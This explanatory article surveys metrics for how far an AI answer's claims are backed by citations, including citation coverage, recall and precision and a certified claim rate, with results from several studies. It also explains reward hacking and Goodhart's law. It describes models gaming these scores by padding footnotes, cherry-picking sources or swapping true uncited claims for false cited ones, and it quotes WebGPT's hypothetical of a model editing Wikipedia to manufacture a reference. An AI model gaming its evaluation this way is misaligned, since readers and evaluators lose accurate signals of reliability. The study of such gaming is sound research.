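# Metrics for how much of a model's output is justified, and how they can be gamed

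## What it means for a model's output to be justified

Chatbots and AI search engines answer questions using large language models, which are programs trained on a great deal of human writing to generate text. Many of them attach citations to their answers, such as links, footnotes, or quotations from web pages. A coverage metric measures how much of an answer comes with grounds of this kind. The simplest one, citation coverage, is the share of claims with at least one citation, whether or not the citation supports the claim. If seven of an answer's ten claims are cited, its citation coverage is 70%.

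A claim is a statement that someone could check and find true or false, such as "The bridge opened in 1931" but not "Hope this helps!" A justification is whatever the output offers as grounds for a claim, such as a citation, quotation, derivation or stated reason. A citation supports a claim when the cited text is enough to establish it. Support can be full, partial or absent, and the judge is the person or, often, the other model that decides which. Readers want reliability, which is how often the claims they would act on are true.

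### Why people measure support instead of truth

A non-specialist can usually check whether a given page supports a claim, while checking whether the claim is true can take a specialist an afternoon. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave this as a reason to make a model cite sources. WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web through a text browser, collected extracts and wrote an answer from them. Paid labellers compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people will prefer.

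The labellers had to judge factual accuracy, among other things, which is hard because claims can be technical, subjective or vague. Judging how well a set of sources supports a claim is much easier. It is also easier to write an unambiguous procedure for this, so labellers agree more often and the developers need less data.

Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick references that labellers will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. WebGPT made false statements less often than GPT-3 did, but they still worried that people would rely on it too much, partly because citations make answers look more authoritative.

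### Five questions about one citation

Suppose a model answers a question about local history with the sentence "The Marlow Street bridge opened in 1931" and a footnote citing a 1950 county survey of bridges. (The bridge and the survey are invented for this example.) A reader can ask five questions about that footnote, and the sentence can fail on any of them.

1. Is a citation present? The sentence fails if it has no footnote. A simple program can check this.
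2. Does the source exist? The model may have generated a plausible title for a survey that the county never published. A catalogue search will usually settle the matter.
3. Does the source support the claim? The survey exists, but the cited page gives 1931 as the year when construction began and has no opening date. Somebody has to read the page to notice.
4. Did the model rely on the source? The survey does give 1931 as the opening year, but the model would have produced that date from its training data anyway, and a search tool found the survey afterwards to go with it. Reading the page will not reveal this. An experimenter would have to change the date on the page to, say, 1928 and see whether the answer changes too.
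5. Is the claim true? The model took the date from the survey and copied it correctly, but the survey has a misprint. The bridge opened in 1934.

Presence, existence and support build on one another, since a source that does not exist cannot support anything. Reliance and truth are less closely tied to the rest. An uncited sentence may be true, and a model that did not use the survey may still give the right year. Reliance matters because a reader who sees a footnote tends to assume that the answer came from the cited source. If it did not, the model would have given the same date even if the survey did not exist, and the next date it produces that way may have no evidence to support it.

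Citation coverage measures only whether citations are present. Two stricter metrics measure whether the cited sources support the statements. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited sources fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that help support the statement they are attached to. Neither metric measures truth, because a source can support a false statement, and a statement can be true even if its cited sources don't support it.

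### Where the idea comes from

Wikipedia required citations long before language models could produce them. Its verifiability policy, as it stood in April 2024, requires an inline citation for every quotation and for any material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. The citation must be to a reliable source that directly supports the material, and editors may remove material that needs a citation but lacks one. The policy exempts statements that nobody would dispute. Anyone who computes a coverage figure must likewise decide which sentences or claims need a justification, because those make up the denominator.

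In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a formal test for model outputs, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence $s$ is attributable to $P$, some parts of a body of documents $K$ (such as all of Wikipedia), if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to $P$, $s$", reading $s$ as of time $t$. To count as AIS, the sentence must be attributable to $P$ and the system must have supplied $P$ along with it.

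Rashkin and colleagues' main example is a conversation in which a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system answers "he was 25 years old". Nobody can test that reply on its own, because it doesn't specify who "he" is or what time it refers to. Annotators have to expand it to its meaning in context, which is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The evidence is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of the album's release (November 1968) but not his age, so the hearer has to subtract. Rashkin and colleagues accept the reply as attributable but list it among the cases that annotators may find hard. Another such case is the total running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, where the evidence gives a time for each film and the annotator must know which films make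 up the trilogy.

AIS deliberately does not measure truth. Rashkin and colleagues take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures. The claim that the bridge opened in 1931 would pass, because that is the opening date according to the misprinted survey.

WebGPT and GopherCite were among the first language models trained to cite sources. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, which was built at DeepMind. The five questions fit it rather well. Its output format has a slot for a quotation after each answer, so a citation is present by design. The software can restrict that slot to strings that occur word for word in the retrieved document, so the quotation exists too. Human raters assessed support by marking whether the quotation was sufficient to convince them that the whole answer was true.

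Menick and colleagues' method does not attempt to guarantee that the quoted evidence is the reason the model generated the claim. Their model, GopherCite, generates the answer first and the quotation second, although the retrieved documents are already in its input when it generates the answer. Raters judged its answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on one set of factual questions and 67% of the time on a set that called for explanations. On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions built around common misconceptions, the model could produce answers that had supporting evidence but were false.

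Under the GopherCite instructions, raters had to mark an answer unsupported if they happened to know it was false. A rater who knew the history of the Marlow Street bridge would therefore fail the 1931 claim under these instructions but pass it under AIS. Two papers can thus both report a share of "supported" answers while measuring different things.

### Other things called coverage

The meaning of "coverage" varies even more. Menick and colleagues use it for the proportion of questions that a model attempts. When GopherCite declined to answer just under a third of the factual questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to 90%. IBM's *Coverage evaluation metric* is the proportion of the output text that also occurs in the input, from 0 to 1. An answer that copied its entire source document and cited nothing would score close to 1 on IBM's metric but have a citation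 coverage of zero.

Coverage can also mean thoroughness, the share of a topic's important points that an answer includes. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) lists coverage in this sense among the qualities that tests of AI systems might score. An answer to a broad question that consists of one footnoted sentence has a citation coverage of 100%, even though it leaves out almost all of the important points.

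In conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of candidate answers instead of a single one, coverage is the probability that the set contains the correct answer. The user picks an error rate $\alpha$ in advance, and the method guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, provided that new cases are exchangeable with the ones used for calibration (roughly, that they come from the same source in no particular order). Someone who took "95% coverage" on a chatbot's product page as this kind of guarantee about correctness would be badly misled if the figure was a count of footnotes.

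### Goodhart's law and gaming

Gaming a metric means raising it without improving the quality it stands for, whether or not anyone intends to. Nakano and colleagues described an extreme case in which a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, would probably strengthen this one if the model ever happened to do it. They thought the risk was very low for WebGPT because it could only send search queries and follow links.

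Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It comes from a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. He said that a pattern found in statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

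That wording leaves open how bad the results get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law holds depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how often the two differ by a very large amount. A model scored on citations illustrates the weak law if it adds footnotes to sentences it would have produced anyway, and the strong law if it replaces a true sentence it has no source for with a false one it can cite.

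*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of a real correlation that is useless as a target. Suppose longer answers tend to be better, but only because informative answers are both longer and better. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better than before. Citations plausibly work the same way, since a careful writer both cites more and gets more right.

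Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. A policy $\pi$ is a way of behaving, such as one particular version of a model. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the reward that the policy earns on average under one reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ the reward it earns under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

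$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two measures, $J_1$ and $J_2$, are hackable if switching from one version of a model, $\pi$, to another, $\pi'$, can raise $J_1$ while lowering $J_2$. Suppose $J_1$ is citation coverage, the share of claims with a citation, and $J_2$ is the share of claims that are true. If $\pi$ cites 60% of its claims and gets 90% right, while $\pi'$ cites 95% and gets 85% right, the measures are hackable.

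Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot. Its owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. The robot then earns more for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the owner rewarded both the attic and the bedroom and left out only the kitchen, this reversal could not happen. Roughly, a proxy can leave things out without causing a reversal if their combined value is no greater than that of any single thing it includes. Citation coverage leaves out whether the source supports the claim and whether the claim is true, which matter much more than whether a footnote is there.

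"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" also proves that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Two reward functions count as hackable if the set contains any two policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, whether or not training would ever make that switch. The paper itself calls its definitions conservative. The definition is also narrower than gaming because it requires the true reward to fall, so it does not cover scattering footnotes over otherwise unchanged text.

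A later definition of reward hacking is closer to what a developer would want to know. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) starts from a base policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. As restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), hacking has occurred if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. To apply this to citations, a developer would start with a model whose better-cited answers tend to be more accurate, train it to maximize citation coverage, and check whether it has become less accurate.

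The same worry about citations in particular had come up on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, before WebGPT existed. LessWrong's *Epistemic Spot Check* page describes a technique, invented by a blogger there called Elizabeth, of fact-checking a small sample of a book's claims to gauge how far to trust the rest. In a comment on her December 2019 post, *How's that Epistemic Spot Check Project Coming*, a reader proposed spot-checking many books and fitting a regression to find out what predicts the result, with citation density as one candidate. Elizabeth replied that citation density probably has some bearing on accuracy, but that a score based on it "is worthless as soon as it becomes popular", because people would write what they were going to write anyway and "throw some citations in on top".

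Another commenter was less worried, arguing that a good prediction system would give the number of citations little weight and would detect authors who gamed the score long before they could write their next book. That may be true of books, but a model in training can produce thousands of new answers a day under the same scoring rule, so the people who maintain the score have less time to catch gaming before it is repeated.

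## Counting claims, citations and support

A coverage figure is a fraction, so anyone who computes one has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, which claims need a citation, and how much of the preceding text a citation accounts for. These decisions can change the score considerably even when the answer stays the same.

### One answer, several scores

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the Marlow Street bridge in ten sentences. Two of them make no claim ("Here is a short history of the bridge" and "Would you like to know more?"), which leaves eight claims. Seven of the eight end in a citation with a quotation from the county survey. A program searches the survey for each quotation and finds six of them; the other is a paraphrase that the model put in quotation marks. A judge then compares the six quotations with their claims and decides that three support the whole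 claim and three support only part of it. For example, one sentence says that the bridge opened in 1931 and cost £40,000, but its quotation gives only the date.

| Metric | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Citation coverage | 7 of 8 claims | 87.5% |
| Strict support among claims with a verified quotation | 3 of 6 claims | 50% |
| Certified claim rate | 3 of 8 claims | 37.5% |

For a study of medical question answering at Johns Hopkins University, *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defined the certified claim rate as the share of all claims that carry a quotation found in the source and are fully supported by it. All three scores correctly describe the same answer, but the highest is more than twice the lowest.

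The 50% strict support figure is the easiest to misread, because its denominator excludes every claim that failed an earlier check. If the model had omitted the citations for its three half-supported claims, strict support would have risen to 100%. The certified claim rate would have stayed at 37.5%, because its denominator would still include those claims.

Suppose the one uncited claim is that the bridge carries traffic across the river. Someone could reasonably call this common knowledge that needs no citation. Citation coverage then becomes seven out of seven, or 100%, and the certified claim rate rises to 42.9%. Someone who counted all ten sentences would instead report citation coverage of 70% and a certified claim rate of 30%.

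### Where one claim ends

The simplest unit to count is the sentence, because a program can easily find sentence boundaries. Liu, Zhang and Liang counted sentences when they audited four AI search engines in 2023 for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) also counted sentences in ALCE, an automatic test of citation quality that they presented in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. For questions whose answer is a list, such as the films an actor has appeared in, ALCE counts each item on the list instead.

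Sentences vary in how much they assert, though. A sentence with three facts passes a strict test only if the source establishes all three, so a model that writes long sentences tends to score worse than one that cites the same evidence but gives each fact its own sentence. Suppose each of the three half-supported sentences about the bridge contains two facts, one of which the quotation establishes, and the other five sentences contain one fact each. Splitting the three sentences turns eight claims into eleven, six of them fully supported, and raises the certified claim rate from 37.5% to 54.5%.

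*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes the usual method, used by FActScore and other earlier systems, in which a language model breaks a text into simple claims and a checker looks for evidence on each one separately. The paper's own method, Claimify, first divides an answer into sentences. A language model then decides whether each sentence contains anything verifiable and deletes the parts that aren't. Next, it looks for ambiguity. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the surrounding text makes the meaning clear, the model rewrites the sentence to remove the ambiguity. Otherwise, Claimify excludes the whole sentence. Finally, the model splits what is left into claims that can be understood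 on their own, with any context it inferred in brackets.

Setting ambiguous sentences aside is sensible for fact-checking, since a checker might otherwise test a claim that isn't in the sentence. It would be riskier in a coverage metric, because the metric would exclude sentences too vague to interpret from its denominator instead of counting them as failures. Claimify set aside 2.4%, 3.2% or 5.4% of sentences as ambiguous, depending on which of three language models it used.

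Deciding when to stop splitting claims is also hard. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of the claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It divides naturally into one claim about each state, but someone could also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". They conclude that splitting claims ever smaller has no clear endpoint, and they leave it out of their criteria for good extraction. Trivial claims can raise a coverage score because almost any source on the subject supports them.

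Extraction can also change what a claim means. In another of their examples, a podcast guest defends government regulation in an episode about electric vehicles, and the extractor reduces this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might then find that he opposes regulation of something else and mark the claim false, even though the original sentence was correct.

The number of claims counted in a text therefore depends on who or what extracts them. For *DEER*, a benchmark for long research reports generated by AI agents, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the claims in two reports, then had language models do the same. The people found an average of 7.22 claims per paragraph. GPT-5.2 found 7.91 when it processed ten sentences at a time, and GPT-5-mini found 5.19 when it processed twenty. Han and colleagues chose the GPT-5-mini setting because it was much cheaper.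 For the same text, the denominator from GPT-5.2 is about 50% larger than the one from GPT-5-mini.

### Which claims need a source

Liu and colleagues held that every statement about the external world needs a source, including obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic". Readers may differ on what is obvious, and a model can get obvious things wrong. They excluded little beyond questions to the user and the system's statements about itself. Gao and colleagues excluded nothing. They accepted that an occasional "I'm happy to help" would count as an uncited statement, because almost every sentence in the outputs they examined needed a citation.

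Zhang and colleagues used a language model to filter the sentences of each medical answer, removing, among other things, "background or common-knowledge framing". This is closer to Wikipedia's practice of exempting statements that nobody would dispute, and it means a model doesn't need a citation to say that high blood pressure is a medical condition. But the filter's decisions also affect the score. To limit this effect, Zhang and colleagues instructed the filter to keep a complete statement if it was unsure.

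The filter removed very little for most of the models they tested. It kept 658 of Claude Opus 5's 674 sentences but only 345 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 792, mostly because Haiku tended to put quoted text straight into its answers, and little of a sentence was left once the program had removed the citations. Haiku had 86 fully supported claims, which is 24.9% of the claims the filter kept but only 10.9% of all Haiku's sentences.

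Han and colleagues keep every claim and sort them into six types.

| Type | Where the claim's evidence is |
|---|---|
| A | In a citation attached to the claim |
| B | In a citation elsewhere in the same section |
| C | In a citation in an earlier section |
| D | Nowhere, because the claim only repeats what the report has already said |
| E | Nowhere, because the claim needs no citation |
| F | Nowhere that anyone can trace |

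Evidence coverage is the share of claims that belong to types A, B and C:

$$\text{evidence coverage} = \frac{|A|+|B|+|C|}{|A|+|B|+|C|+|D|+|E|+|F|}$$

Evidence coverage counts a claim if there is a source to check it against, whether or not that source supports it. Han and colleagues illustrate the types of claim with four sentences about solar cells. One cites a source for efficiencies above 45% in laboratories. Two others, on the reason for the improvement and on how much land solar farms will need, depend on the same citation. The last says that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, and has no source. Evidence coverage is therefore three out of four, or 75%. If the report repeated one of these points in a summary, the repetition would be a type D claim and coverage would fall to 60%, even though the report would be no worse sourced.

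A separate metric, claim factuality, measures whether the sources support the claims. Its denominator contains only types A, B and C, so it excludes the hurricane claim. If the source supports the other three claims, claim factuality is 100%, even though a quarter of all the claims have no source. Readers of this score also need to see evidence coverage.

Sorting claims into the six types is also difficult. In the setting that Han and colleagues chose, GPT-5-mini scored 67.5 out of 100 against human labels on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. It scored 79.0 on the simpler task of separating types A to C from the rest, the distinction that evidence coverage depends on.

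### How far one citation reaches

In ordinary writing, a footnote at the end of a paragraph often covers the whole paragraph, but a program that counts citations needs a more definite rule. Liu and colleagues assigned each citation only to the sentence that contains it, so a five-sentence paragraph with all its citations in the last sentence counts as having one cited sentence.

Zhang and colleagues made the rule adjustable by having a citation cover the $k$ claims immediately before it, but none from before the previous citation. They set $k=1$ for their main results, then recalculated citation coverage on the same answers for other values of $k$.

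| Model | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 71.9% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1% | 78.4% | 82.1% | 83.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, so its coverage depends almost entirely on the rule. It ranks last of the five models at $k=1$ and third at $k=5$. Models that cite after every sentence are hardly affected. In the bridge example, if the uncited claim comes just before a cited one, setting $k=2$ raises citation coverage to 100% without anyone having to classify the claim as common knowledge.

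Han and colleagues use a language model, rather than a fixed distance, to find which earlier sentence a claim depends on, and the claim inherits that sentence's citations. In the reports they examined, only 62.5% of the claims that had a source somewhere carried a citation of their own. With inheritance, their checker could test about 91%. They compared the inherited citations with those that people had assigned to 131 claims, and about 71% of the inherited citations were right. Collecting every citation within a certain distance found more of the right citations, up to 93%, but also brought in many irrelevant ones.

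A generous rule is fair to writers who cite by the paragraph, and it does less harm if a later check tests whether the source supports each claim. Han and colleagues treat inherited citations as candidates for such a check. Evidence coverage counts types B and C before anyone has read the source, so it lacks this safeguard.

### Recall and precision

Citation recall and citation precision do require someone to read the sources. Liu and colleagues define recall as

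$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations fully support}}{\text{statements that need verifying}}$$

and apply the test for attribution that Rashkin and colleagues had proposed, with all of a statement's cited pages taken together. A model could score well on this by citing every page on the internet after every sentence, so they pair it with precision:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs}+T_{ps}}{N}$$

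$N$ is the number of citations in the answer, and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their statement. $T_{ps}$ is the number of partly supporting citations that get credit. They get credit only if no single citation fully supports the statement but all of the statement's citations together do.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source for each benefit. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count and precision is 100%. If one source had covered both benefits, a second that mentioned only cholesterol would not have counted. They also combine precision and recall into citation F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high.

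Gao and colleagues replaced the human annotators with a language model trained to decide whether one text entails another. Write $\phi(p, h)=1$ if the model decides that text $p$ entails statement $h$, and $\phi(p, h)=0$ otherwise. Let $C_i$ be the passages cited for statement $s_i$. The statement has a recall of 1 if $C_i$ is not empty and

$$\phi(\text{concat}(C_i),\, s_i)=1,$$

where "concat" joins the passages into one text. The recall of an answer is the average over its statements.

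Precision depends on a test for irrelevant citations. A citation $c_{i,j}$ is irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the other citations can do so without it:

$$\phi(c_{i,j},\, s_i)=0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c_{i,j}\}),\, s_i)=1.$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The answer's precision is the average over all its citations. Gao and colleagues did not penalize a second source that supports the whole statement, because people often cite more than one source for an important point. They acknowledge that the test overlooks citations that only partly support a statement.

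The two definitions of precision usually agree, but they can differ. If the sentence on cycling had a third source that also covered only cholesterol, all three citations would earn credit under the formula of Liu and colleagues, and precision would be 100%. ALCE would mark both cholesterol sources irrelevant, because the sentence is still supported when either one is removed. Precision would then be 33%, even though the sentence needs one of the two.

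Both definitions give no credit to a citation that supports half of a sentence if nothing supports the other half. A model's precision can therefore fall because a sentence includes an unsupported claim, even if the cited source was well chosen.

Gao and colleagues tested ALCE on an answer copied from the top search result and cited to it. The citation scores were almost perfect. They relied on separate measures to detect this copying, since a whole passage reads unnaturally as an answer and its first two sentences leave out too much. Their experiments on a set of ambiguous factual questions also show that citation recall can be only loosely connected to correctness, which they measured as the share of expected short answers that appear in the output.

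| How ChatGPT answered | Correctness | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| From five retrieved passages | 40.4 | 73.6 |
| The same, choosing the best of four answers by citation recall | 40.2 | 84.8 |
| From memory, with citations found afterwards | 38.3 | 26.7 |

Choosing answers by citation recall raised citation recall by 11 points but did not improve correctness. Human raters also found the citations better, so the selection helped readers who want to check an answer. Answering from memory lowered citation recall by 47 points and correctness by about two.

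### From the 2023 audit to SourceCheckup

Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 questions to each of four search engines in February and March 2023 and had 34 annotators judge the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
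| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat lowers the average recall considerably; the other three systems average 65%. Annotators rated YouChat's answers the most useful and Bing Chat's the least, although Bing Chat had the best precision. Liu and colleagues suspected that systems with better citation scores often copied or closely paraphrased web pages, including sentences that did not quite fit the question.

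The choice of questions could also change the published recall of one of these systems by 27 points. Perplexity.ai had a recall of 85.3% on one set of factual questions whose answers were lists, and 58.1% on questions that people had just posted to a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

These systems are now more than three years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Later work moved towards automatic judges and higher-stakes subjects. SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge the web sources that other models cited in answers to medical questions. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, at least half of the responses lacked full support.

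That result is not directly comparable with the 51.5% from 2023 because it counts whole responses, and a response fails if even one claim lacks full support. If an answer contains seven claims and each has a 90% chance of full support, independently of the others, about 52% of answers will fail. The same system could therefore have nine in ten claims pass and about half of its responses fail.

### The Johns Hopkins study

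Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a nurse or doctor could verify an answer without opening another document. When a citation points to a whole web page or guideline chapter, the reader has to search for the relevant passage. Zhang and colleagues therefore required models to quote their evidence, and their judge could use only the quotation. This is stricter than the earlier tests, since Liu and colleagues' annotators could use whole web pages and ALCE uses 100-word passages.

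The sources were four clinical guidelines on preventing heart disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Zhang and colleagues sampled 74 subsections and had GPT-4o mini write three questions from each, 222 in total. In each set, one question asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the matter with a patient. DeepSeek V4 Flash then selected the guideline sections relevant to each question. All 14 models received the same selection, so differences in searching could not affect the comparison. Zhang and colleagues prompted the models to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each claim.

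A program then checked whether each claim had a citation and whether the quotation occurred in the cited section, allowing for differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, and for omissions marked by an ellipsis. For claims that passed, DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether the quotations supported the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicted it. The percentages below are all out of the model's total number of claims. The last column shows the result of a later search for better quotations.

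| Model | Has a citation | Has a verified quotation | Fully supported (certified claim rate) | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 99.8% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100% | 96.5% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
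| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5% | 97.9% | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1% | 90.2% | 36.3% | 81.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1% | 55.2% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Eleven of the 14 models attached a verified quotation to at least 90% of their claims. Their certified claim rates range from 33.1% to 78.3%, even though they look about equally good on citation coverage, which ranges from 92.1% to 100%. Claude Opus 5 has slightly better citation coverage than Claude Sonnet 5 and slightly worse than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 has twice the certified claim rate of either.

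The three models at the bottom mostly failed earlier, by leaving claims uncited or altering the quotations. The number of quotations counted as altered also depends on the matching rule. Only 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the source character for character, but allowing for formatting and omissions raised this to 69.0%.

For Opus 5, nearly all the losses came at the last stage. The judge found that 244 of its 645 claims with a verified quotation were fully supported, 399 were partially supported and two were unsupported. Counting partial support would have raised its score from 37.1% to 97.7%. In one typical case, Opus 5 said that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation confirmed the dose and the purpose but did not mention the 12 weeks.

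Long sentences account for some of the gap in strict support between Opus 5 (37.8%) and GPT-5.4 (76.9%). About half of Opus 5's quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with under a third of GPT-5.4's, and both models did worse on long claims. But Opus 5 did worse than GPT-5.4 at every length. On claims of fewer than 25 words, its quotations gave full support 59.3% of the time, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4's mix of sentence lengths, Opus 5's strict support would rise to only about 45%.

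The exact percentages call for some caution. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment three times and reported the first round as their main result. Opus 5 scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 75.6%, 81.3% and 78.5%. A different judge, Grok 4.3, graded both models more harshly, but the gap between them was similar. The questions were also easier than many real ones, because each was written from a guideline section that contained the answer.

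### What better quotations recovered

Zhang and colleagues suspected that much of the missing evidence was already in the guidelines. They took the partially supported claims whose problem was an addition, meaning a detail that the quotation did not mention. DeepSeek V4 Flash then searched the sections that the answering model had received and copied out text to fill the gap, and a program confirmed that the text appeared there. This succeeded for 316 of 345 claims by Opus 5. Adding the 244 claims that already had full support brings the total to 560 of its 658 claims, or 85.1%.

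Opus 5 had a certified claim rate of 37.1%, but most of the other 62.9% of its claims also had evidence in the material it was given. It quoted too little of that evidence. Among the eleven models that quoted reliably, the spread shrinks from 45 points to 11 after the search, so much of the difference between them came from how they quoted.

A change to the prompt supports the same conclusion. The original prompt asked for a short passage from the source. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a passage that supported every point in the claim, the quotations became 27% longer on average. The certified claim rate rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, while citation coverage barely changed for most models.

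The recovered figure is probably somewhat too high. The program confirmed only that the new text appeared in the guideline. The same model that searched for the text also judged whether it completed the support, and no second judge checked its judgment. Finding the evidence afterwards also doesn't show that the answering model used it.

The two percentages also have different uses. The 37.1% is the relevant figure for a nurse reading the original answer, because she does not have the recovered quotations and would still have to open the guideline for most of Opus 5's claims. The 85.1% is closer to the share of claims that the guidelines support. An operator could raise the certified claim rate by running the search before displaying each answer. This would save the nurse time but would not make the claims more accurate.

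Of the 98 claims by Opus 5 that still lacked full support, 54 overstated something in the quotation, for instance by presenting a treatment that doctors may consider as one they should give, or by applying advice for one group of patients to everyone. The search did not attempt to repair these. Overstated claims make up 8.2% of Opus 5's claims and 4.5% of GPT-5.4's, a much smaller gap than the one between their certified claim rates. The certified claim rate counts an overstated recommendation, which could change a patient's treatment, the same as a missing detail, which may need only a longer quotation.

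## How support is judged, and how the judge errs

Citation recall, citation precision and the certified claim rate all depend on a judge to decide whether a source supports a claim. The judge may be a person, a small model trained to compare two texts, or a general-purpose language model given written instructions. All three kinds of judge make mistakes, and the same answers can get very different scores from different judges.

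### Three kinds of judge

Human annotators can follow a paraphrase, do a subtraction, and notice that a source is about a different person with the same name. They are also slow and often disagree. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited VeriScore, which automatically extracts checkable claims from an answer and compares each one with web search results. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims. For each claim, they saw the user's prompt, the sentence the claim came from, the neighbouring sentences and up to ten search results. They could not use their own knowledge. If the evidence covered only part of a claim, they had to answer "cannot tell from evidence", which counted as unsupported. They agreed on 78% of the claims both had labelled for support.

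Judgments of support also depend on how well the judge knows the subject. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, 2026) compared a language-model judge with paid experts on long research reports. The experts and the model agreed on which of two reports had better citation recall 63% of the time when the questions were close to the experts' own fields, and 53% of the time when the experts had written the questions about subjects they knew intimately. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know a literature well have more specific expectations about how much support a claim needs. The samples were small, though (60 and 75 comparisons).

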